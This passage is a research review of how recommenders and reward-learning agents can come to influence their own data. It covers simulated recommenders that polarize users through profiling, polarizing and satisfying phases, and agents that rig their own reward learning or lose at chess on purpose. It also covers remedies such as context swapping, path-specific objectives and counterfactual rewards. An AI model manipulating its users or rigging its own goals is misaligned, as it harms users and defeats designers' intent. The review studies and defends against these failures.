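The result is more fragile than the one for population-based training. In 30 runs, including the original five, 10 agents ended up mostly cooperating. Krueger and colleagues also had to give the agent a favourable start by setting its imaginary previous move to "cooperate" and planting one artificial memory of earning −1/2 for defecting. Without this help, the agent always learned to defect. Where cooperation took hold, it was still there after 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it would last for ever.

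So a designer can't assume that a system is myopic just because its algorithm gives future rewards zero weight. (Whether a system that really was myopic would be safe is a separate dispute.)

### A simulated news site

The unit tests have no users in them. To see whether the same thing could happen in a recommender, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how likely it is to visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. A step of the simulation works like this:

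1. The software draws a user type at random, with loyal types more likely to come up.
2. The recommender, a small neural network that predicts which article the user will click on, chooses a type of article for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article, with more interesting types more likely.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article goes up.

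Step 4 produces both forms of shift. A user type's loyalty score rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. A type with an interest of 0.8 therefore gains 0.024 per visit, and a hundred such visits make it about 11 times as likely to be the next visitor, relative to a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. Interests change more slowly. Each time the recommender puts a type of article on top, the user type's interest in it increases by 0.003, and the software then rescales all of the user type's interests to keep their overall size constant.

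The experimenters used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. The trials came in pairs that started from the same random numbers. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the learners with the most accurate predictions over the least accurate ones. (It left the settings alone, so it did nothing but select.)

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster and left those interests further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

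A recommender that learns faster could have more influence regardless of its incentives, so Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of shift at equal levels of accuracy. The recommenders with population-based training caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

The 60% figure is not a reliable guide to real recommenders, because it comes from one simulated site and is hard to reconcile with the published equations. Taken literally, the equations imply that even the most single-minded user clicks on their favourite type of article only about 24% of the time, so either the actual simulation had more predictable users or "accuracy" meant something other than the share of clicks predicted correctly. The pattern also appeared only when user types were about equally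 common at first and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's evaluations, each learner is scored before it can return to an environment it has influenced.

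In the game against one's past self, a learner that cooperates improves the next step for whichever learner takes its place, and its own reward depends on the previous learner's move. Defecting earns 1/2 more whatever that move was, so defectors score higher on average and the outer loop copies them.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests almost to the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked for Q-learning, where no agent ended up mostly cooperating.

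Swapping failed on the simulated news site. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, its main effect was that the recommenders learned less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the site diverge and a recommendation that suits one audience may be wrong for another.

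That is a serious limitation, since real groups of users grow apart too. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, but people on a real platform share articles and talk. Other researchers have tried to change the objective so that it doesn't reward influencing users, an approach known as path-specific objectives.

### From test problems to deployed systems

Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into their simulated news site, where showing an article always increases interest in it by an amount they chose. The simulation can therefore show that one training method exploits such effects more than another, but it provides no evidence about how strongly real articles change real readers, or how often deployed recommenders exploit such changes.

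The recommenders without an outer loop also changed their users, but less. Finding that a platform's users had changed would therefore not be enough for an auditor to conclude that its training had revealed an incentive to change them.

An outer loop can reward systems for shifting their own data if it selects among them by how they perform on people they have already influenced. Population-based training doesn't have to select this way. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report that developers have so far made little use of the method in the later stages of training language models. They trained eight models at a time on reasoning problems and on tasks such as managing a calendar, and copied the stronger models over those that had fallen well behind. This beat eight independent training runs with the same computing budget on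 all four sets of tasks. They chose which models to copy by scoring them on a separate set of tasks fixed in advance. A model gains nothing in this selection by shifting its data, because nothing it did earlier can make those tasks easier.

A video service can do this without population-based training. Suppose it runs an A/B test of two recommenders for a month and keeps the one with more clicks in the last week. The experiment is an outer loop with a one-month horizon, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks. If one version happens to build habits that lead to more clicks later, the service will tend to keep it. Russell had this mechanism in mind for simple supervised learners.

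It is less clear how strong such selection is in practice. *Scheming AIs* points out that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, and considers trying several algorithms and keeping the best too weak to matter much for its question. A company that runs a handful of A/B tests a month makes far fewer selections than the software in these experiments, which could make one after every step. But selection can work without the recommender discovering a complicated plan, as long as its versions vary a little in how much they change users and the company keeps the ones that score well.

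Engineers could also look for the shift directly. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) developed what they describe as the first detector designed to tell shift caused by a model's predictions from shift with other causes. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, in which cases in one range of values get "yes" and cases in another get "no". After a set number of cases, usually 1,000 in the experiments, it swaps the two. If predictions influence later cases, the mix of incoming cases should change with the swaps, whereas outside trends should be mostly unrelated to them.

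In simulations, the detector reliably found strong effects and raised false alarms in no more than 20% of runs. It still worked when there were sudden outside changes, unless these came more often than the swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with confirmed shift of this kind, so they added artificial feedback to three real datasets. On two of them, the detector caught nearly all but the weakest effects. It failed on the third, a set of credit card transactions of which only 0.172% were fraudulent.

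They also tested an older detector that raises an alarm when a model's error goes up. It missed the effect every time, because the feedback made the model more accurate. Engineers who monitor a recommender this way would get no warning that it was making its users easier to predict.

A drawback of the new detector is that some of its predictions are deliberately wrong. A video service using it would have to show some viewers recommendations it had no reason to think they would like. The service would also have to start running the detector early. When Gower-Winter and colleagues ran it alongside a model that was itself causing feedback, detection got worse as that model handled more of the cases, because the model soon pushed the data into a stable state with no further shift to detect.

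## Incentives to change the user or to bias what is learned

Gower-Winter and colleagues' detector checks for shift once a system is running. Engineers can also check for the incentive beforehand by working out what the system's decisions can affect and how those effects feed back into its reward. Researchers who did this found two problems that people often treat as one.

In user tampering, the reward rule stays fixed and the system changes the user. For example, a video service's software that earns a point per click might turn a viewer into someone who clicks more. In rigged learning, the system influences which reward rule it ends up with. Suppose the service asks each viewer which genre they want, then scores its software on how much of that genre they watch. If a viewer tends to answer "comedy" after a comedy and "documentaries" after a documentary, software that controls the timing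 of the question can pick the genre that will determine its score without changing the viewer.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards and circles are everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the first node affects the second. A dashed arrow into a square marks information the system has when it decides.

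In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) drew such a diagram for a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. The system has a record of its recent recommendations and the user's clicks. It makes a recommendation, adds the user's response to the record, and receives a reward if the user clicked. In the simplest version of the diagram, arrows run from the recommendation to the record and from the record to the reward.

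Kasirzadeh and Evans show with an example that this version leaves something out. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's opinions and interests, which the system can't observe directly. Opinions affect clicks, and recommendations can affect later opinions, so the new node creates another route to the reward:

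recommendation → later opinions → later clicks → reward

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, proved that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control something if and only if a path runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. In their example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance, but not student illness, which affects the results but does not depend on the decision. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive" and finds that a simple content recommender can have one over its users' opinions.

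The path shows only that an incentive is possible. To find out whether one exists, Carey and colleagues check whether the best policy's expected reward would change if opinions developed as they would have under some other decision, with everything else unchanged. If it would, the incentive exists.

Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post the user sees raises the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, up to a maximum of 75%. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing posts brings 12 expected clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones brings about 18. If those seven posts had no effect on the user's opinions, the same sequence would bring only 9.9. Compared with showing only left-wing posts, the sequence loses about two clicks directly but gains about eight by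 changing the user.

### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's opinions. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

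The definition of exploiting user tampering covers some behaviour few people would object to. Suppose viewers get bored of comedy after three clips in a row. Software that learns to offer something else after the third clip would meet the definition, because switching would have no benefit if clips didn't affect what viewers wanted next.

To see whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They created five types of user with these initial chances of clicking:

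| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the software multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, but centrists don't become polarized. The chance of a click can't go above 0.75, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side.

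The recommender used Q-learning and gave future clicks almost full weight, with a discount factor of 0.999. It could observe only how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic form of Q-learning over the neural network version more common in large recommenders because the basic form provably converges to the best policy. After training, they ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. For left-wing users, it had three phases:

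1. Profiling. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, the recommender mostly shows centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's clicks indicate where they stand.
2. Polarizing. In the second quarter it mostly shows right-wing posts, even though the user rarely clicks on them.
3. Satisfying. In the second half it mostly shows left-wing posts, which the user now clicks on more often.

Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly got what they already liked. The three phases also appeared with types of user not seen in training, such as one who starts by clicking on 50% of left-wing posts and 5% of other posts.

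A strong-left user who reaches the cap has also become more predictable. At first, the best forecast for any left-wing post is "no click", which is right 60% of the time. At the cap, it is "click", which is right 75% of the time. Predictability and clicks rise together here, as Russell's argument requires, because the assumed effect only raises the chance of a click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple baseline policy, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then uses whichever source has had the highest click rate. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because it suggests training settles on tampering even when other policies do about as well. But the baseline also polarizes people, by accident, because about three of its ten random posts come from the side the user opposes. If each of those posts raised the chance of a click by a quarter, three would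 be enough to raise a strong-left user's chance from 0.40 to the cap. The similar rewards therefore don't show that a recommender gains little from polarizing its users. A better comparison would be with a policy trained on users whose opinions never change, as the definition of exploitation requires.

### Does seeing the other side polarize people?

The simulation assumes the polarizing effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their version of it greatly simplified and base it on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 American Twitter users and offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent figures on the opposing side.

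Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale of policy opinions. Bail and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every question about the account's messages. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that shift could have been due to chance. So even this experiment supports the simulation's rule for only one of the two sides. It also measured opinions rather than clicks, and Bail and colleagues couldn't rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind.

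Most of the other evidence goes against the rule. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found no backlash in three survey experiments, even under conditions where theory suggested it was likely. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a review in French, describes a 2021 experiment by Levy with 17,635 people. Content from the other side reduced their hostility to the opposing party but had no effect on their political opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side, with no measurable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes.

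The tone of the opposing posts may matter. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested counterarguments that a language model had tailored to each participant. According to Wippell's *What Drives Polarization*, the result shows that opposing arguments don't always divide people or always bring them together, and that much depends on how someone makes the case.

Recent work still doesn't support the simple rule. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the social media feeds of 9,386 Americans, in some cases by adding posts likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes of them. Averaged over five algorithms, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*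 (2026) still describes the results of such field experiments as mixed.

A recommender that tried the simulated strategy on real people would therefore probably waste a quarter of its recommendations. But the result about learning doesn't depend on this particular effect. Q-learning found the strategy because some recommendations gained more clicks later than they lost at first, and it could exploit any other effect of that kind. The simulation doesn't show whether real recommenders can produce such an effect, or whether they could find it among millions of items and users.

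### Path-specific objectives

A designer could try to prevent user tampering by penalizing the system for changing people's opinions in bad ways, but would then have to specify which changes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead propose removing any incentive to change opinions. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no accepted ranking of them and it may be unethical for a company to impose one. The market price of an asset can also be delicate, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

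A path-specific objective counts only the reward that a decision produces without going through the delicate part. To compute it, engineers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour, then calculate the reward as if it had developed that way, whatever the system actually did. In the earlier example, if they hold the user's opinions at their starting point, 30 left-wing posts score 12 clicks and the plan with seven right-wing posts scores 9.9, so the system no longer gains by polarizing the user.

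Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It has three options:

- The long path always works, but the ice cream has partly melted on arrival, so the reward is 1.
- The short path gives a reward of 10, but someone is standing in the way.
- Barging pushes that person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path.

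An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person were still on the path. Barging then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way round for a reward of 1. The designers prefer the agent with the lower reward because the reward function leaves out something they care about. If the reward function included a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent would score −1 and the other agent would still score 1.

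In another version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this behavior, because the agent still responds to changes that it had no incentive to cause. Similarly, if a recommender built this way happened to polarize a user through random exploration, it would go on to serve the polarized tastes.

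To test the method on recommendations, Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. When the outer loop selected among recommenders, it scored them as if interests had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: interests stay fixed, interests develop as they would under random recommendations, or each reader's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

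Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as intended. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, slowed the drift at first by slowing learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing a reader the same topics, which changes the reader's interests faster than a random mix would.

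### Why shifts continue without an incentive

A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post by Armstrong and Gorman, gives an example that shows both the value and the limits of removing an incentive. A site suggests up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves after declining one. The user has a 50% chance of accepting each cat post and a 40% chance of accepting a first panda post. But reading one panda post turns the user into an enthusiast who accepts every later one.

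Five cat posts bring 0.97 expected clicks and five panda posts bring 2, so a system that maximizes clicks will show pandas. If engineers calculate expected clicks as if the user's opinion of pandas never changed, the total for the panda posts is only 0.66 and the system shows cats.

If the user instead accepts the first panda post with a probability of 55%, pandas score 1.16 and beat cats even with opinions held fixed. The system shows pandas because the user already likes them slightly more, and the user still becomes an enthusiast. A system with no incentive to change someone also has no incentive to avoid changing them, so it will do so whenever the recommendations that are best on other grounds have that effect.

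For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate part of the environment is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives rough handling. The left-wing and right-wing users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation are stable as long as they see posts from their own side, because those posts don't affect them. A path-specific objective should therefore prevent most of the polarization there. The readers of the simulated news site are unstable, since ordinary good recommendations change them.

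Empirical evidence is needed to tell which of these simulations real people resemble. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. They also say that the content a person finds most interesting might be content that would radicalize them. A single example can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no good way to prove that a system is stable.

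Armstrong and Gorman describe a subtler failure, using a mobile game that chooses opponents for its players. The game sells two equally good swords, one of them flashy and expensive. A new player who loses to someone with the flashy sword overrates it and buys one. Engineers could remove the software's incentive to cause this mistake by predicting purchases from the player's original opinion of the swords. But a match also affects what the player knows about the game, and the software may still benefit from influencing that. If the matches that teach players the most useful lessons for sales also make them overrate the flashy sword, the software will keep choosing those matches. In a reply, the researchers who developed the idea of control incentives agreed that a system with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman think this understates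 the danger, because a system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

Holding opinions fixed is also difficult in practice, because engineers need to know what those opinions were before the system influenced them, and a user's clicks are poor evidence of that. Carey and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on people who have each seen only one post, but this would leave much less usable data. A fixed record also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who takes up politics for reasons of their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. Avoiding this requires an estimate of how preferences would have changed without the system's influence. Except for effects one step ahead, engineers can't determine the path-specific effect by experiment alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

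### Rigged learning

A recommender that earns a point per click has a reward rule from the start. Other systems have to learn their goal from people, and some act on what they have learned so far while they are still learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how such an agent can bias its own learning.

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to want and treats the answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so a child who learns to want banking will get a reward of 10, and one who learns to want medicine will get 1. The child knows this when choosing which parent to ask. Whether the child can bias the answer depends on what each parent would say.

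Suppose the parents agree with each other, and are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. Asking either parent then simply reveals which career they favour. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *uninfluenceable*, because facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. Formally, the process must satisfy

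P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over every possible environment μ. The agent's experience changes its beliefs about which environment it is in, but P(R | μ), the link from environments to reward functions, stays fixed.

Next, suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the choice of parent doesn't change the odds. The process is *unriggable*, meaning no policy can change the expected result of the learning. But it is still influenceable, because the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's career depends on which one the child asks.

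The child can't be learning a fact about the parents here. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right whenever she would say "banker". By the same reasoning, medicine must be right whenever the father would say "doctor". If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both careers would have to be right, which is impossible.

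Finally, suppose the child knows for sure that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now *riggable*. The child expects a reward of 10 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, and so asks the mother. The child already knows both answers and is choosing between them, so this isn't really learning.

In all three cases, the child ends up certain about what to want. A preference learner that stops at the first answer will likewise record a clear preference, even when a second question would have revealed a conflict. If it can also choose the question, it can record whichever preference is easiest to satisfy.

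Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected rewards and the same best behaviour. The equivalent's rewards can look strange. For the parents who answer independently, the reward when both would say "banker" has to be 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. When they would disagree, it is an equal mix of the two. If the mother says "banker", the child gives these two cases equal weight, and their rewards average to the pure banker reward.

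### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can do a lot of damage to an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it still plays the side the coin assigns but gets the reward if the other side wins.

With or without the swap, the agent has a 50% chance of a reward for a white win and a 50% chance of a reward for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent has to lose to get its reward, and losing deliberately is much easier than winning. An agent that maximizes its reward will therefore swap and then lose on purpose.

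Worse, a riggable process can lead a learner to choose an action that lowers its reward by every standard it might learn. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up wanting, then asking her is worse by both standards, because it lowers the banker reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor reward from 1 to 0. The child still asks her, because doing so secures the easier standard and a reward of 9, while asking the father gives a reward of only 1.

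Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. But for any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the agent makes one.

### A counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the right reward by what the agent would have learned if it had behaved in some default way. They illustrate this with a reward written in an envelope. An agent whose task is to maximize the reward written there an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the task is to maximize whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the task is to maximize the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still tamper with the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

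They tested this in a simulated world of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Picking up the money earns 10 by the banker's standard, picking up the stethoscope earns 1 by the doctor's, and each step costs 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it values the two standards equally. For the counterfactual agent, the default behaviour is to go to the mother, so the right standard is the one she would name.

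Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. In this table, the "apparent" reward is the one the standard agent maximizes, and the "true" reward follows the mother's answer:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its apparent reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
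| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but must walk over and ask her before the answer counts. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because either parent would commit it to the less rewarding career. Its apparent reward is more than five times the counterfactual agent's, but it has achieved nothing by the standard both parents would have given it. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong answer half the time.

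The true reward follows the mother's answer only because the experimenters made going to her the default. If the default had been going to the father, the same method would have made his answer the right one. The remedy stops the agent from choosing its own standard, but the designers still have to choose a default well in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers would also have to define exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

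Protecting a reward rule from influence does not protect the user. The rule "one point per click" is uninfluenceable, since nothing a recommender does will change it, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarized its users under that rule. They also argue that several remedies for tampering with reward functions, including counterfactual ones, can't simply be carried over to recommenders, because those remedies assume that the hidden variable they protect doesn't affect what the system observes next. A user's opinions do affect the next click, and a recommender that couldn't observe clicks would have nothing to learn from. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives don't need this assumption, and they can treat either a user's opinions or the reward-learning process as the delicate part.

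## Retraining loops that narrow choices without an incentive to do so

Routine retraining alone can make a recommender bring about the behaviour it predicts, even if the recommender is optimised only for the next click and is not rewarded for changing its users. Engineers fit a model, deploy it, collect the data it helped to produce, and fit the next model to those data.

### A forecast that becomes accurate

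Suppose a video service forecasts how often a viewer will click on cooking videos, and gives videos with higher forecasts a better place on the page. The viewer's click rate is 0.3 plus half the forecast.

The service starts with a forecast of 0. The viewer clicks at a rate of 0.3, so the engineers retrain the model to forecast 0.3. The higher forecast leads to better placement, which raises the click rate to 0.45, and they retrain again. The next rates are 0.525 and 0.5625. The gap between the click rate and 0.6 halves each time, and at 0.6 the forecast and the click rate agree, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

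The model is now perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compares its forecasts with the viewer's clicks will find nothing wrong. But the viewer would click only 30% of the time if the forecast were 0, so half of the clicks are due to the forecast.

The viewer has also become harder to predict. At the start, guessing "no click" was right 70% of the time, but now the best guess, "click", is right 60% of the time. As with the comedy forecasts, exaggerating would lower the average squared error, which is 0.3 − 0.1p for a forecast of p. Retraining doesn't produce exaggerated forecasts, because the engineers fit each new model to the last round of data as if those data were fixed.

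### When retraining settles

In the notation used earlier for learning and steering, retraining replaces the current model φ with whichever θ minimizes Risk(θ, D(φ)). This step leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, since such a model already fits its own data best. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. In words, people must react weakly enough to a new model, compared with how steeply the loss rises away from the best one. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the cooking example,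 ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so each round halves the distance.

If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, the users of a navigation app might all take a road when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, and all avoid it otherwise. A low forecast then causes a jam, so the retrained model forecasts a 100% chance of one. Everyone avoids the road, it stays clear, and the next model forecasts a 0% chance. The forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% forever, because no stable forecast exists.

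In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the restriction on how people react by requiring a mixture of models, rather than a single model, to be stable. Their result covers any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. They proved that an equal mixture of all the models such a learner has used is stable to within its average regret per round. To use the mixture, a service would pick one of its past models at random each time.

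The proof compares the models the learner used with any single fixed model. Because the learner has no regret, the fixed model can't have done much better on the data that came in. The only other difference is chance variation in the data, which averages out to zero because each round's data are drawn fresh after the learner has chosen its model. The navigation app can apply the result by retraining on its whole history instead of only the latest round. Its forecasts then settle close to 50%, and no fixed forecast would have done better on the jams that followed.

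A version of the theorem covers people whose behaviour depends on every model they have encountered, as with a music service that has shaped someone's listening for years. Farina and Perdomo see their work as explaining why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops, but it rules out only a learner that always has a reason to switch to some other fixed model. A viewer's tastes can still become extreme, as long as the successive models fit them well along the way. Stable models can also be bad, and Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with cases in which the stable model has the highest error of all.

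### Tastes that grow when fed

The viewer of cooking videos reacts only to the current forecast and would go back to 30% if the service dropped the forecast. Other researchers have studied cases where each recommendation has a lasting effect on what people want.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a viewer with a separate level of interest in each item, which the logistic function converts into a probability of clicking. Interest rises by a fixed step after a click and falls by the same step if the viewer sees the item and doesn't click. At an interest of 1, the viewer clicks 73% of the time, so interest is nearly three times as likely to rise as to fall. At −1 the odds are reversed. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the service keeps showing the item forever, interest is certain to diverge to plus or minus infinity. The viewer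 ends up almost always or almost never clicking on the item, which makes them very easy to predict.

Even random recommendations narrow a viewer's interests, though slowly. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every learner designed to pick good items soon narrowed both its recommendations and the viewer's strongest interests to the same five. This happened faster when the learner used the viewer's true interests instead of estimates. Adding a little noise to the true interests sped up the narrowing further, because it turned up items in which the viewer's interest grew faster, but more noise slowed it down. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which lets a service limit how often it shows any one item.

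These results depend on the direction of the feedback. In a simpler version of the model without chance, each showing turns an interest of μ into (1 + k)μ + b. If k is positive, interest generally grows without limit. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.2, interest settles at 2 wherever it started. People who tire of what they see often may be closer to this second case. Jiang and colleagues' simulation includes some similar cases, perhaps by accident. It draws each item's step at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowers interest for about half the items. Interest in those items should hover around indifference, although the paper says that interest in every item goes to an extreme.

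Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders learn about one video from people's reactions to similar ones. In their own model, the learner describes each video by a list of features and each viewer by a matching list of weights. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score for the video, which the logistic formula turns into a forecast. Videos with higher scores appear more often. After each response, the learner adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

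The viewer is assumed to be more likely than forecast to like any video with a positive score, and less likely than forecast to like any video with a negative score. With Kalimeris and colleagues' formula and a moderately sensitive viewer, a score of 0.5 gives a forecast 62% chance of liking the video, but the true chance is 79%. The learner therefore raises the score. At a score of 1, the forecast is 73% and the true chance is 85%. By a score of 2, the gap is only half a percentage point, because people with firm opinions hardly change them.

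Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the learner stops adjusting only when all its weights are zero, which makes it forecast 50% for everything. From any other starting point, the overall size of the weights increases at every step. The proof assumes that no feature is a combination of the others. In simulations starting from real film and song ratings, forecasts for liked items moved towards 1 and those for disliked items towards 0. The speed of these changes depends on how sensitive the viewer is and how large the learner's adjustments are.

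This doesn't contradict Farina and Perdomo, whose theorem keeps the weights within bounds and concerns how well the models fit on average. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that viewers always like each recommended video a little more than predicted. If they always liked it a little less, the same equations would shrink the weights towards zero, provided the adjustments were small.

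Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, treat a person's taste p and each item q as arrows of length 1. Their affinity, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, taste changes to

p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets the size of the step. People therefore move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, a pattern called biased assimilation.

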